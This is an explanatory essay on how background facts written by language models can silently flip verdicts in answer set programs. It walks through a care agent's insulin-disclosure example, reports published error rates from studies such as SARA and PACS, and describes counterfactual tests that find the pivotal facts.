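# Detecting and containing errors in machine-generated background facts before they change rule-based verdicts

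## How a rule program reaches a verdict from facts a language model wrote

A rule program is a set of formal rules that software called a solver applies to the facts of a case to reach a verdict, such as "this disclosure is permitted" or "that claimant is ineligible". Ethical codes and organisational policies suit this form because anyone can read the rules and the solver applies them the same way each time. However, the rules alone are rarely enough to reach a verdict. A privacy rule may forbid disclosing health information without listing everything that counts as health information, and the *case facts*, which come from the record of a particular case, will not list it either. Programmers used to supply these missing *background facts* by hand, but some systems now ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to write them. Models get some of them wrong and leave others out,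 and one such error can change a verdict from "forbidden" to "permitted" even though every step of the solver's logic is valid.

### Rules, facts and answer sets

Answer set programming (ASP) is a way of writing rule programs that took its name in 1999. Its programs describe what counts as a solution and leave the search to the solver. Lifschitz (2019), in *Answer Set Programming*, a textbook for the widely used solver clingo, introduces the notation with a rule about countries:

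```
large(C) :- size(C,S1), size(uk,S2), S1 > S2.
```

The part before ":-" is the head and the part after it is the body. ":-" means "if", the commas mean "and", and capital letters mark variables, so the rule defines a country as large if its population exceeds that of the United Kingdom. A fact is a head with no body, such as `size(france,65)`. Given the populations of France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, clingo replaces the variables with the available constants (a step called grounding) and derives `large(france)` and `large(germany)`. The given and derived facts form the *answer set*, also called the stable model. Anything not in the answer set counts as false.

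A body may also contain the word "not", which causes most of the trouble. In Potassco's *Introduction*, part of the guide by clingo's developers, "not p" expresses the absence of evidence for p. The solver accepts "not p" when it cannot derive p, which logicians call negation as failure. One of the prompts in *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) contains a very small example, with the fact `p(a)` and the rule `q(X) :- p(X), not r(X)`. Nothing yields `r(a)`, so "not r(a)" holds and `q(a)` follows. ASP also has a stricter negation, written "-p", which holds only if a fact states it or a rule derives it.

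Negation as failure lets a programmer write defaults with exceptions. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, give the standard case:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

The solver derives that Tweety flies from the fact `bird(tweety)`, without needing a separate fact that Tweety is not a penguin. Rajasekharan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Natural Language Understanding with Large Language Models and Answer Set Programming*, argue that default rules like this can model most commonsense knowledge. They put exceptions in a separate predicate, `abnormal_bird`, so that a programmer can add ostriches later without changing the main rule. The same method suits policies, which often contain "unless" clauses.

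Defeasible logic gets a similar effect by ranking rules. "Birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" are both defeasible rules, meaning rules that stronger ones can override, and the penguin rule ranks higher. The solver accepts a conclusion if it can prove the conditions of a rule supporting it, and if every rule for the opposite conclusion either has an unprovable condition or loses to a higher-ranked rule. The test for unprovable conditions has the same role as "not" in ASP, so a missing fact can cause the same errors. ASP can express such priorities too. Ishay and Lee had models turn BoardgameQA, a benchmark of conflicting rules with explicit preferences, into ASP programs, and the best model reached 96.3% accuracy.

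### From a written policy to a verdict

The first step is writing the rules, which a person can do and a language model increasingly does. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Answer Set Programs*, Ishay, Yang and Lee (2023) had to guide GPT-3 through logic puzzles in stages, asking it for the objects in the puzzle, then the predicates relating them, then the rules. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026) gave nine models an empty file, access to the solver clingo and one hour. Three of the four strongest models wrote rule sets that answered every test question in CLEVR, a benchmark of questions about pictures of simple solids.

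Next, a model extracts the case facts from the description or record of the case. In *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025), a model converts "Sam moved to the bathroom" into `go_to(sam, bathroom)`. A person can compare the fact with the sentence it came from.

Background facts are not based on any such sentence. Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026), in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, illustrate why a solver needs them with a children's reading exercise. In the passage, the arctic fox's coat turns white in winter, and the pupil must judge whether this happens because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. A solver working from a faithful translation cannot reach an answer, because the passage never mentions that white surfaces reflect light. They add that it is often hard to predict which obvious assumptions need stating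 until a chain of reasoning has failed because one was missing.

Earlier systems filled this gap without asking a model for its general knowledge. Rajasekharan and colleagues wrote commonsense rules by hand, for instance that friction and speed vary inversely, and the system in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* learned its rules from stories with known answers. Both methods work only for subjects that someone has prepared. Cotnareanu and colleagues instead have the language model complete an if-then statement. The "if" part comes from what the solver has already established, and the model adds a "then" part that doesn't follow by logic alone. The same model then scores the statement for plausibility and relevance, and adds it to the program if both scores exceed 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Commonsense on Demand* (2025), models also write commonsense statements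 for individual problems, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

The solver then receives all the facts and rules together. Higuera Ruiz and colleagues, in their experiments, pass the facts about the picture, the facts about the question and the rules to clingo in a single call, and the answer is whatever the resulting answer set contains. By this point, a fact copied from a medical record looks the same as one a model produced from memory.

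### The insulin example

A care agent, an AI system that looks after people in sheltered housing, finds a diabetic resident unconscious. A neighbour is at the door, and the agent considers telling the neighbour that the resident uses insulin. The case record yields two facts:

```
action(tell).
discloses(tell, insulin_use).
```

The policy has three rules:

```
forbidden(A) :- discloses(A,I), health_info(I), not excused(A).
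excused(A)   :- emergency(A), not safer_option(A).
permitted(A) :- action(A), not forbidden(A).
```

In words: an action is forbidden if it discloses health information and has no excuse; an emergency excuses it unless there is a safer option; and any action that is not forbidden is permitted. Neither the record nor the policy settles whether insulin use is health information, whether an unconscious diabetic is an emergency, or whether some other course would protect the resident as well with less disclosure. The language model has to supply that knowledge. It writes two background facts and no others:

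```
health_info(insulin_use).
emergency(tell).
```

The solver substitutes `tell` for A and `insulin_use` for I, and the verdict follows in four steps.

1. No fact and no rule head yields `safer_option(tell)`, so "not safer_option(tell)" holds.
2. `emergency(tell)` is a fact. Both conditions of the second rule hold, and the solver derives `excused(tell)`.
3. The first rule requires "not excused(tell)", which now fails. No other rule has `forbidden` as its head, so `forbidden(tell)` cannot be derived and "not forbidden(tell)" holds.
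4. `action(tell)` is a fact, so the third rule yields `permitted(tell)`.

The formal definition of a stable model confirms the result. *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988) proposed a test for any candidate set of conclusions. The test deletes every rule whose body contains "not B" where B is in the set, removes the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules, and derives what follows from the resulting negation-free program. The candidate is stable if this produces exactly the same set. Here the candidate contains the four facts plus `excused(tell)` and `permitted(tell)`. Because it contains `excused(tell)`, the test deletes the rule for `forbidden`. The remaining rules, "excused if emergency" and "permitted if action", together with the facts, produce the same set.

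Now suppose that the agent could call an ambulance and give the medical details to the dispatcher alone. A safer option exists, and the model failed to mention it. Add the missing fact:

```
safer_option(tell).
```

Once `safer_option(tell)` is added, step 1 fails because `not safer_option(tell)` no longer holds, so the emergency no longer excuses the disclosure. The first rule then yields `forbidden(tell)`, and `permitted(tell)` drops out of the answer set. The two facts the model supplied were true, but adding another true fact reverses the verdict, which makes `safer_option(tell)` a pivotal fact.

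A version in defeasible logic would behave the same way. It would have a rule against disclosing health information, a higher-ranked rule that lifts the ban in an emergency, and a top-ranked rule that reinstates the ban where a safer option exists. If the program contains no fact about safer options, the top rule never applies and the emergency rule lifts the ban.

### Why a true fact can remove a conclusion

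In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A conclusion follows when it is true in every situation where all the premises are true. A new premise can only rule out situations, so whatever followed before still follows. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Negation as failure breaks it because "not p" holds when the program cannot derive p, and an addition to the program can make p derivable.

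Suppose a classical solver treated the three insulin rules as definitions, with "if and only if" in place of "if". Given the same four facts, it would return "unknown", because they don't establish whether a safer option exists. To get "permitted", someone would have to add the premise that there is no safer option. If `safer_option(tell)` were then added too, the solver would report a contradiction. A classical system therefore gives a visible signal both when a needed fact is missing and when premises conflict.

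When the solver in Cotnareanu and colleagues' system returns "unknown", the system asks the language model for another commonsense statement. They also show that, provided commonsense never contradicts the premises, the answer does not depend on which commonsense statements the model supplies. This follows from monotonicity, because if one batch of statements led to "true" and another to "false", the two batches together would be contradictory. The same does not hold for the insulin program, where the model's two facts lead to "permitted" but adding `safer_option(tell)` changes the verdict to "forbidden", even though all three facts are true and compatible.

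Giving up negation as failure would reduce accuracy, however. Ishay and Lee ran the same tasks with a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a monotonic formalism, in place of clingo. On problems in the MultiLogicNMR benchmark that ask whether a conclusion holds in every answer set, accuracy averaged 35.8% with SMT, barely above chance, and 92.9% with ASP. The SMT version returned "unknown" on 94.5% of these problems, but that was the right answer to only about a third of them. A care agent that returned "unknown" this often would be of little use when a resident is unconscious.

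When an ASP program gives a definite verdict, a wrong one looks just like a right one. Some ASP programs have several answer sets, and some have none, which at least alerts the operator. Gelfond and Lifschitz showed that a *stratified* program, one in which no predicate depends on its own negation, has exactly one. The insulin program is stratified because the solver can settle `safer_option` first, then `excused`, then `forbidden`, then `permitted`. It therefore returns exactly one of "permitted" and "forbidden", whatever background facts the model writes for these predicates. An integrity constraint, a rule with an empty head, can rule out a combination of facts. For example, `:- fly(X), penguin(X)` in Potassco's *Basics* eliminates any answer set with a flying penguin. The insulin program has no integrity constraints, so it can't reject a bad set of facts this way.

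Clingo prints a notice when a predicate appears in a rule's body but never as a head, as `safer_option` does here. The notice helps to catch misspelt names, but it would also appear if there were no safer option, and it would vanish if the model had supplied a `safer_option` fact about some other action. Programmers also turn it off. Potassco's small library file *reify-defined.lp*, for example, declares certain predicates as defined to avoid warnings. A printed proof helps a little more. The solver that Rajasekharan and colleagues used, s(CASP), can justify an answer with a proof tree, and the tree for `permitted(tell)` would include `not safer_option(tell)` as a branch. A careful reader might question that line, although nothing in the tree marks it as doubtful.

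Rewriting the exception with the stricter negation would still let a missing fact produce a wrong verdict. If the second rule required `-safer_option(A)`, the excuse would hold only where the model had asserted that no safer option exists, and a program with no information about safer options would derive "forbidden". If the neighbour was the only help available and the model left out that assertion, the program would block a disclosure the policy allows. The rule's author can choose which verdict missing information leads to, but the verdict still depends on what the model wrote.

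### Errors in the rules

The care agent could also have reached "permitted" through a faulty rule. If the programmer had forgotten the condition "not safer_option(A)", the program would have permitted the disclosure even with complete background facts. Correcting the rule once fixes every case it affects, whereas a model can produce a new wrong background fact with each new case. Background knowledge describes the world rather than the policy, so a model's statement "if the coat turns white, it reflects the sun" is background knowledge even though it has the form of a rule.

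Models make errors when they write rules. Higuera Ruiz and colleagues took their facts from the benchmarks' annotations, so wrong answers were due to the rules alone. Claude Opus 4.7 failed on 2.9% of test questions and GPT-5 on 27.6%. Most of Opus's failures were wrong answers, which are harder to notice than missing ones. Ishay and Lee had models write both the facts and the rules, then revise their programs after seeing clingo's output. This nearly eliminated syntax errors on three puzzle benchmarks, but 127 of the 258 remaining failures were programs that ran properly and returned a wrong answer set.

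Higuera Ruiz and colleagues held the facts fixed and tested the rules. To study errors in background facts, we do the opposite and assume from here on that the rules are correct. A wrong verdict in the insulin case then comes from background facts that the model got wrong or left out.

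## What makes a background fact wrong, and how often models get them wrong

Whether a background fact is wrong depends on how the world is and on what the author of the rules meant by the predicate. For example, `safer_option(tell)` is right if another course would protect the resident just as well with less disclosure, because that is what "safer option" means in the policy. A model can be wrong about the world, misinterpret the program's terms, or leave out a fact the rules need.

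### Five faults in the insulin example

A *false assertion* is a fact that is untrue on any fair reading. Suppose the phone network is down and the neighbour is the only help within reach, but the model writes `safer_option(tell)`. As before, that fact changes the verdict to "forbidden", but this time the agent withholds information it could have shared under the policy.

The earlier case, in which the model left out the ambulance, was an *omission*. Omitting `safer_option(tell)` or `health_info(insulin_use)` can wrongly permit the disclosure, while omitting `emergency(tell)` can wrongly forbid it. Omissions are also harder for a reviewer to notice, because there is no line in the program to question.

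Models can also write background knowledge as a rule, and the rule may be a *generalisation that ignores exceptions*:

```
safer_option(A) :- action(A), can_phone(ambulance).
```

In words, if the agent can phone an ambulance, it has a safer option than whatever it is considering. This is usually true, but when the ambulance is an hour away and the neighbour is a nurse, the rule makes the program forbid a disclosure that the policy allows. Adding the condition `not ambulance_too_late` would correct the rule, but the program would then need a fact about the delay, and leaving it out would be an error of omission.

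Sometimes a model states a correct fact under the wrong predicate. `medical_info(insulin_use)` is true in plain English, but the policy's rule uses `health_info`, so the solver finds no health information and permits the disclosure, even if nobody is in danger. The argument can also be wrong. A model might write `safer_option(call_ambulance)`, meaning that calling an ambulance is the safer option, when the program needs `safer_option(tell)`, meaning that there is a safer option than telling. The line looks fine to a reader but has no effect on the verdict. If the wrong predicate appears elsewhere in the rules, the program gets a false assertion as well as an omission.

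Finally, a fact can be *contested*. Suppose the ambulance is ten minutes away and the neighbour is a retired nurse. One doctor thinks phoning the dispatcher is the safer option, and another that the ten minutes matter more than the resident's privacy. They agree about the distance, the diagnosis and the neighbour's training, but still disagree about `safer_option(tell)`. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, such as not knowing how far away the ambulance is, because finding out the distance would not settle the doctors' disagreement.

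### Whether a contested fact is an error

People often disagree, even about everyday statements. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) had 2,046 people judge 4,407 statements, with about 23 people per statement. They found that 89% agreed that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, but only 12 of 21 agreed that eighty percent of success is showing up. People agreed more on simple, literal statements than on sayings like this, so they would probably disagree less about a fact such as what insulin treats.

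Trained people also disagree about terms that call for judgement. In *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), two annotators decided whether passages from real confidentiality agreements entailed, contradicted or left open a given claim. They disagreed on 19% of the labels, mostly about whether a conclusion followed from the text or needed an unstated assumption.

A contested fact can be an error only if something settles what the term means. If a statute defines health information to include prescriptions, a model that leaves out `health_info(insulin_use)` is wrong, even if many people would leave it out too. If nothing settles the term, there is no correct value, and it seems odd to call either answer an error. The fault lies in presenting the verdict as if the matter were settled. This is hard to avoid with a plain ASP fact, because either including or omitting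 it takes a side.

### PACS: counting how many people would reach each conclusion

In *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026) try to build this disagreement into the reasoning. ARGOS, the earlier system that adds commonsense statements until the solver can answer, treats common sense as the same for everybody. Their new method, Probabilistic Abductive CommonSense (PACS), drops that assumption. One of their examples is whether to bring a gift to a birthday party when nobody has mentioned gifts. Two people can reason correctly and still disagree because they start from different beliefs.

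PACS defines the probability of a conclusion as the share of people whose own beliefs, together with the premises, entail it:

```
AP(S, c) = E_R [ 1( S ∧ L(R) ⊢ c ) ]
```

S stands for the premises, c for the conclusion and L(R) for everything that person R believes. The sign "⊢" means "entails". The function 1(...) equals 1 if the entailment holds and 0 otherwise, and E_R takes the average over people. If the beliefs of 70 people in 100 lead to c, the probability is 0.7. PACS counts c as true if more people would conclude that it is true than false.

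Nobody can list what everyone believes, so PACS uses a language model to sample lines of reasoning:

1. The model translates the problem into logic and proposes several possible next thoughts, each in English and in logic.
2. A solver checks whether the thoughts so far settle the question.
3. If they do not, PACS scores each line by how many combinations of truth values remain possible and how many variables remain open. It keeps the lines with the lowest scores and extends them.
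4. Each line that ends in an answer stands for one person, and the majority answer wins.

Cotnareanu and colleagues compared PACS with ARGOS and with self-consistency, which samples 20 chains of reasoning from the model and takes the most common answer without using a solver. Abductive-FOLIO contains logic problems from which annotators removed a necessary link, for example by changing "professor" to "teacher" in some places. CosmosQA and QUAIL test reading comprehension, and Disamb-QA tests ambiguous pronouns. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for Llama 3 8B and then for Llama 3.3 70B.

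| Benchmark | PACS | ARGOS | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive-FOLIO | 82 / 88 | 78 / 80 | 71 / 77 |
| CosmosQA | 82 / 91 | 82 / 90 | 80 / 90 |
| QUAIL | 80 / 84 | 73 / 80 | 70 / 75 |
| Disamb-QA | 88 / 93 | 80 / 83 | 81 / 92 |

PACS did best on problems that needed several steps of reasoning. On Abductive-FOLIO, it clearly beat ARGOS with the larger model, but with the smaller model the confidence intervals overlapped. On CosmosQA, it gained almost nothing, partly because the models made more mistakes there when translating into logic.

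These scores, based on the benchmarks' answer keys, show that PACS often finds the intended answer. They don't show that 70% of its sampled lines correspond to 70% of people, and there is reason to doubt this. Nguyen and colleagues treated the probability of a model answering "yes" as the share of an imagined population that would do so. The resulting agreement scores correlated with those of real people at 0.43 at best, while the reliability of the human scores themselves was 0.60. PACS also discards lines that make little progress towards an answer, so it may overestimate how many people hold beliefs that settle the question quickly.

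Using PACS with negation as failure would also cause a problem because PACS stops a line once the question has an answer, which is safe only in a monotonic logic. In the insulin program, a line that stopped after `emergency(tell)` would count as a vote for "permitted", even if the same person would later have thought of the ambulance.

### Why a majority cannot settle every fact

Even a perfect estimate of what most people believe would not make an ethical or legal fact true. If a statute defines health information, a poll doesn't determine whether the definition covers insulin use. Whether a resident can safely wait ten minutes is a medical question, and most people know little about it. Privacy rules also exist partly to protect people from disclosures their neighbours would think harmless. The formal definition of PACS partly meets this objection by averaging only over people qualified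 to solve the problem. But Cotnareanu and colleagues don't say how to identify those people, and in practice a single language model is used in place of all of them.

The objection is weaker when a policy itself relies on common opinion, for example by protecting whatever a reasonable person would consider private. The share of people who agree is then evidence about the fact, though a court or an ethics board may still make the final decision.

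A majority vote on the conclusion can also conflict with majority votes on the individual facts. Suppose three people all accept that insulin use is health information. Ana thinks there is an emergency and no safer option. Ben thinks there is an emergency and a safer option. Cleo thinks there is neither. Only Ana's beliefs lead to "permitted", so PACS would forbid the disclosure by two votes to one. If the three voted on each fact instead, they would accept the emergency and reject the safer option, and the rules would permit the disclosure. Majority rule alone doesn't settle which vote the designer should hold. An estimate close to 0.5 is therefore more useful as a warning that people disagree than for choosing the verdict.

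### How often models write wrong facts

Estimates of how often models get background facts wrong vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. The highest figures come from *Commonsense on Demand*, in which Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr had two models write a commonsense statement for each of 2,000 sentence pairs from the SNLI benchmark and 2,000 from the harder ANLI. They classed 36% of gpt-oss-120b's statements as wrong on SNLI and 43% on ANLI. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 56% and 62%.

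However, these figures measure how helpful the statements were, not whether they were true. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was given the correct answer and rated from 1 to 10 how much each statement helped in working out the relationship between the two sentences. Any score below 9 counted as wrong, so a true but unhelpful statement would fail, while a false one that pointed towards the correct answer could pass. The researchers checked only a small sample by hand, so the share of false statements could be well below 36% or, less probably, above it.

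The experiment gives better evidence that generated statements can mislead. In one pair, a woman was helping a girl with an experiment, and the model had to judge whether a mother was helping her child. The model wrote that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child, then wrongly concluded that the woman was the girl's mother. On SNLI pairs where the first sentence neither supports nor contradicts the second, Llama's accuracy fell from 57% without generated statements to 32% with them. Accuracy on these pairs also fell for gpt-oss-120b, from 96% to 74%, even though its overall accuracy rose slightly. The two prompts differed in other ways too, but the drops suggest that both models used the statements to draw conclusions that the text did not support.

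*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring how often background facts are false. Its system takes a model's step-by-step answer, translates each step into logic, and has a model supply any premises the step needs. For example, to get from "Charlie was born in 2005" to "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023", the system adds the rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. A judge model then decides whether each commonsense premise is acceptable, given the context and the step it supports. The judge accepted 84% of these premises on tax cases, 91% on logic puzzles and 93% on biomedical questions.

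That leaves between 7% and 16% unacceptable. The true share may be higher, because a judge model can make the same factual errors as the model it judges and a solver had already removed premises that contradicted earlier ones. Neither this experiment nor the one in *Commonsense on Demand* counts omissions, since both rate only the statements a model wrote.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) reports error rates on encyclopaedic facts for 20 models, ranging from 2.0% for GPT-5 Mini to 18.2% for Llama 4 Scout. One model gave 1977 as the birth year of the cinematographer Robbie Ryan, whereas Wikipedia gives 1970. Newer models may well do better, but most facts a policy needs are harder to check than a birth year. For example, nobody can look up in an encyclopaedia whether telling a particular neighbour is the safest way to help a particular resident.

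### Missed exceptions

Linguists call statements like "birds fly" generics. A generic describes a kind in general and allows for exceptions, and its truth doesn't depend simply on how many members of the kind fit it. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) point out in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* that "Canadians are right-handed" is false even though most Canadians are. A model that turns a generic into a rule has to work out which exceptions to include.

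Early results were poor. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) took generics that a model had accepted, mentioned an exception, and asked about the generic again. People still accept that birds fly after hearing that penguins don't, but all seven open-weight models tested became less likely to agree. On invented generics such as "Birds have property P", four models' agreement fell to zero. Irrelevant remarks, for instance that hoes can cut grass, also made models change their answers.

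Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning with generics. Several of the strongest models did well, but most models either treated generics as universal statements or failed to separate what follows by default from what follows with certainty. A model that makes the first mistake might read "phoning an ambulance is safer" as "phoning an ambulance is always safer" and write the faulty rule in the insulin example. Step-by-step reasoning did not help, and among models that had scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by 11% on average.

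Newer models can write formulas that identify exceptions to a rule, but these formulas often mark too many objects as exceptions. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on sets of small artificial worlds with 9 to 12 objects each. In each problem, some objects broke a default rule, and the model had to write one formula to identify the exceptions. A solver then checked whether the formula removed every conflict and counted the exceptions. The strongest models usually found a formula that worked, but it marked about 1 to 1.5 more objects per world as exceptions than the solver's minimum. Part of that excess may be unavoidable, because the solver could choose exceptions separately for each world, while the model had to use one formula for all of them. On new worlds, the excess roughly doubled. In the strictest version, where a formula had to work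 whatever the unobserved facts were, many formulas that had worked on the original worlds failed on new ones.

Too many exceptions can do as much damage as too few. If the model made an exception to the ambulance rule whenever a neighbour was nearby, the program would permit disclosures that the policy forbids. All three experiments also showed the model the exceptions, or the objects that broke the rule, so none measured how often a model misses an exception that nobody has mentioned, which is the situation the care agent faces.

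### Errors in facts taken from tax cases

Tax law is one of the few areas where researchers can hold the rules fixed and test how model-written facts affect the verdict. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) introduced the SARA dataset in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. They simplified nine sections of the US tax code, wrote short cases to go with them, and translated both by hand into Prolog, a logic programming language that also uses negation as failure. Their program answered every case correctly.

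Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, kept the human-written rules but had twelve models translate each case into facts and each question into a query. On 172 yes-or-no questions that need no arithmetic, the resulting programs scored between 76% and 81%, with an average of about 79%. The same models scored between 83% and 92%, with an average of about 89%, when they answered directly from the text of the statute and the case.

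The human-written rules gave the correct answer to every case when people wrote the facts, so nearly all of the wrong verdicts must come from the facts and queries the models wrote. Kordjamshidi and colleagues do not break these errors down by kind, but their instructions to the models suggest that many could be true facts in the wrong form. A `son_` fact has to list the child as "agent" and the parent as "patient", a house has to go under "patient" and not "location", and a death needs both a start date and an end date. A model can correctly identify who is whose son and still write the fact in the wrong form. Errors of this kind would also fit the small difference between older and newer models, with GPT-4o at 76% and Gemini 3 Pro at 80%.

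The ten-point gap could also exist because models had seen the dataset in training and remembered the answers. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested for this by having models pick out the original wording of a case from near-copies. Their estimates of contamination ranged from about 25% for GPT-4o to over 90% for Gemini 3 Pro. But memory doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, which was 9 points for GPT-4o and 12 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 6 for GPT-5.2, whose estimated contamination was about 70%. Faulty translation probably accounts for most of the gap, though the experiment can't show exactly how much.

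The number of wrong verdicts probably understates the number of faulty facts. Holzenberger and colleagues wrote their yes-or-no cases in pairs, one where a provision applies and one where it does not. If a missing fact stops the program from deriving that the provision applies, the program will get the first case wrong but the second right by luck.

This doesn't make direct answers safer in general. The researchers also repeated the yes-or-no questions that do need arithmetic after changing the numbers in the rules and cases. GPT-5's direct accuracy fell from 98% to 73%, while its accuracy with Prolog stayed at 95%.

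SARA mostly tests case facts rather than background facts. Apart from time, its statutes leave only four everyday concepts undefined, among them kinship and the fact that a marriage ends when a spouse dies. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), which uses SARA to test when a system should defer to a person, notes that the dataset's creators edited the statutes to be self-contained and unambiguous. Contested facts therefore hardly arise in SARA, and models would probably do worse with a policy that depends on words like "emergency".

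Real contracts leave more unsaid. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, they moved 71 from "entailed" to "neutral", the label for claims that the text neither entails nor contradicts. Many of these conclusions were legally sound but needed an unstated assumption. The researchers then had five models translate the contract text, the claim, and any assumptions into logic, and passed the result to a solver. Some models invented assumptions that had no basis in the text, such as obligations that outlast the contract.

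Even so, all five models lost valid conclusions more often than they reached unsupported ones. With gpt-oss-120b, the solver wrongly returned "neutral" on 25% of all examples and wrongly found an entailment or contradiction on 8%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 29% and 2%. A model can break a proof by using two names for the same thing, so not every lost conclusion comes from a missing background fact. But a check that looks only at the facts a model wrote could still miss a large share of the errors.

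## Which facts would flip the verdict if they were wrong

A model can get a background fact wrong without affecting the verdict. In the insulin example, the emergency excuses the agent for telling the neighbour, so the disclosure is allowed whether or not insulin use counts as health information. That fact doesn't need checking here. A fact is *pivotal* if changing its truth value, and nothing else, changes the verdict. Anyone with the rule program and a solver can find the pivotal facts.

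### Changing one fact at a time

The test has four steps:

1. Run the solver on the facts as the model left them and record the verdict.
2. Change one background fact, deleting it if the program contains it and adding it if not.
3. Run the solver again. If the verdict differs, the fact is pivotal.
4. Undo the change and go on to the next fact.

The rules and the case facts stay the same throughout. In *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) similarly divide the facts in a database into "exogenous" facts, which stay fixed, and "endogenous" facts, which are open to question. The user decides which facts are endogenous, so someone who suspects errors in a table of film directors can test that table alone.

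For the insulin program, the test gives these results:

| Change | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None | permitted |
| Delete `health_info(insulin_use)` | permitted |
| Delete `emergency(tell)` | forbidden |
| Add `safer_option(tell)` | forbidden |

Changing either of two facts would flip the verdict, but the model generated only one of them. A test that covered only the model's output would miss the other, `safer_option(tell)`. Its omission made the verdict wrong when the agent could have called an ambulance.

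The test therefore needs a list of atoms, which are predicates filled in with particular names, including atoms the program doesn't assert. The fullest list is the Herbrand base, which Bertossi (2021), in *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning*, defines as every predicate combined with every constant in the program. The insulin program has three background predicates and two constants, `tell` and `insulin_use`, which give six background atoms, including the meaningless `emergency(insulin_use)`. Filling in the rules from the case facts gives a shorter list. The only action is `tell` and it discloses only insulin use, so A must be `tell` and I must be `insulin_use`. Removing the atoms that the case facts settle and those that other rules derive, such as `excused(tell)`, leaves the three atoms in the table.

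Clingo's printout of the filled-in rules can omit facts that belong on this list. While grounding, clingo drops the condition `not safer_option(tell)` because nothing in the program could make `safer_option(tell)` true. The directive `#external safer_option(A) : action(A).` makes clingo keep the condition and lets the operator switch the atom on and off without grounding the program again.

A list built this way includes only things the program already names. Suppose the policy defined a safer option as any alternative that discloses less. The missing fact might then be about calling an ambulance, and if no fact or rule mentions an ambulance, that fact won't appear on the list. Meliou and colleagues don't solve this problem, because their method for explaining why an answer is missing starts from a given list of facts that the database might lack.

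The same test can cover a background rule if a programmer adds a condition to the rule. Suppose the model has written that the agent has a safer option whenever it can phone an ambulance. The programmer can add a condition such as `rule_applies(A)` to that rule and supply `rule_applies(tell)` as a fact. Deleting that fact switches the rule off for this case.

Some programs can also have more than two outcomes. Thapa (2026), in *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation*, gives an approval policy in which high risk blocks an applicant unless they are cleared, and an audit clears an applicant unless they are blocked. An eligible, high-risk applicant with an audit is therefore blocked only if they are not cleared, and vice versa. Thapa uses a semantics that leaves the approval undefined, whereas clingo would return two answer sets, one with the approval and one without.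 The test then has to distinguish "approved", "not approved" and "unsettled". In this example, each of the five possible single changes settles the verdict, two for approval and three against.

### Errors that matter only together

Now suppose that the model takes the unconscious resident to be asleep. It writes nothing about an emergency, and it adds `safer_option(tell)` because the agent could simply wait. The verdict is "forbidden", and changing the facts gives these results:

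| Change | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Delete `health_info(insulin_use)` | permitted |
| Add `emergency(tell)` | forbidden |
| Delete `safer_option(tell)` | forbidden |
| Add `emergency(tell)` and delete `safer_option(tell)` | permitted |

The only fact that would flip the verdict if it alone were changed is `health_info(insulin_use)`, which is correct. Correcting either of the two errors alone would not flip the verdict, but together they stop the agent from getting help. A reviewer who added only the emergency and reran the program would see the same verdict and might conclude that the emergency made no difference.

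Sometimes no single fact is pivotal, but two errors together would change the verdict. Thapa and Staab (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Stratified Datalog*, describe a program that approves an application if the applicant is eligible and not blocked. A violation blocks the applicant, and so does high risk unless someone has reviewed the case. If high risk is the only fact in the program, the application fails, and no single change alters that. Adding both eligibility and a review leads to approval. An operator who tried only single changes would wrongly conclude that the refusal would hold whatever the truth about the doubtful facts.

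### Contingency sets and responsibility

The same difficulty arises in defining what caused an event. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, consider a candidate who wins an election 11–0. No single vote made the difference, but it would be odd to say that nobody's vote was a cause of the win. They count a vote as a cause if it would have been decisive had some other votes been different. If five of the winner's voters had chosen the opponent, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. They define a voter's degree of responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that must change to make that voter's vote decisive. Each of the winner's voters therefore has a responsibility of 1/6 in the 11–0 election and 1 in a 6–5 election.

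Meliou and colleagues adapted these ideas to databases. A *counterfactual cause* of an answer is a pivotal fact, meaning that removing it alone removes the answer. An *actual cause* is a fact that becomes a counterfactual cause once some set of other facts, called a *contingency set*, is removed. The *responsibility* of an actual cause is 1/(1+k), where k is the size of its smallest contingency set.

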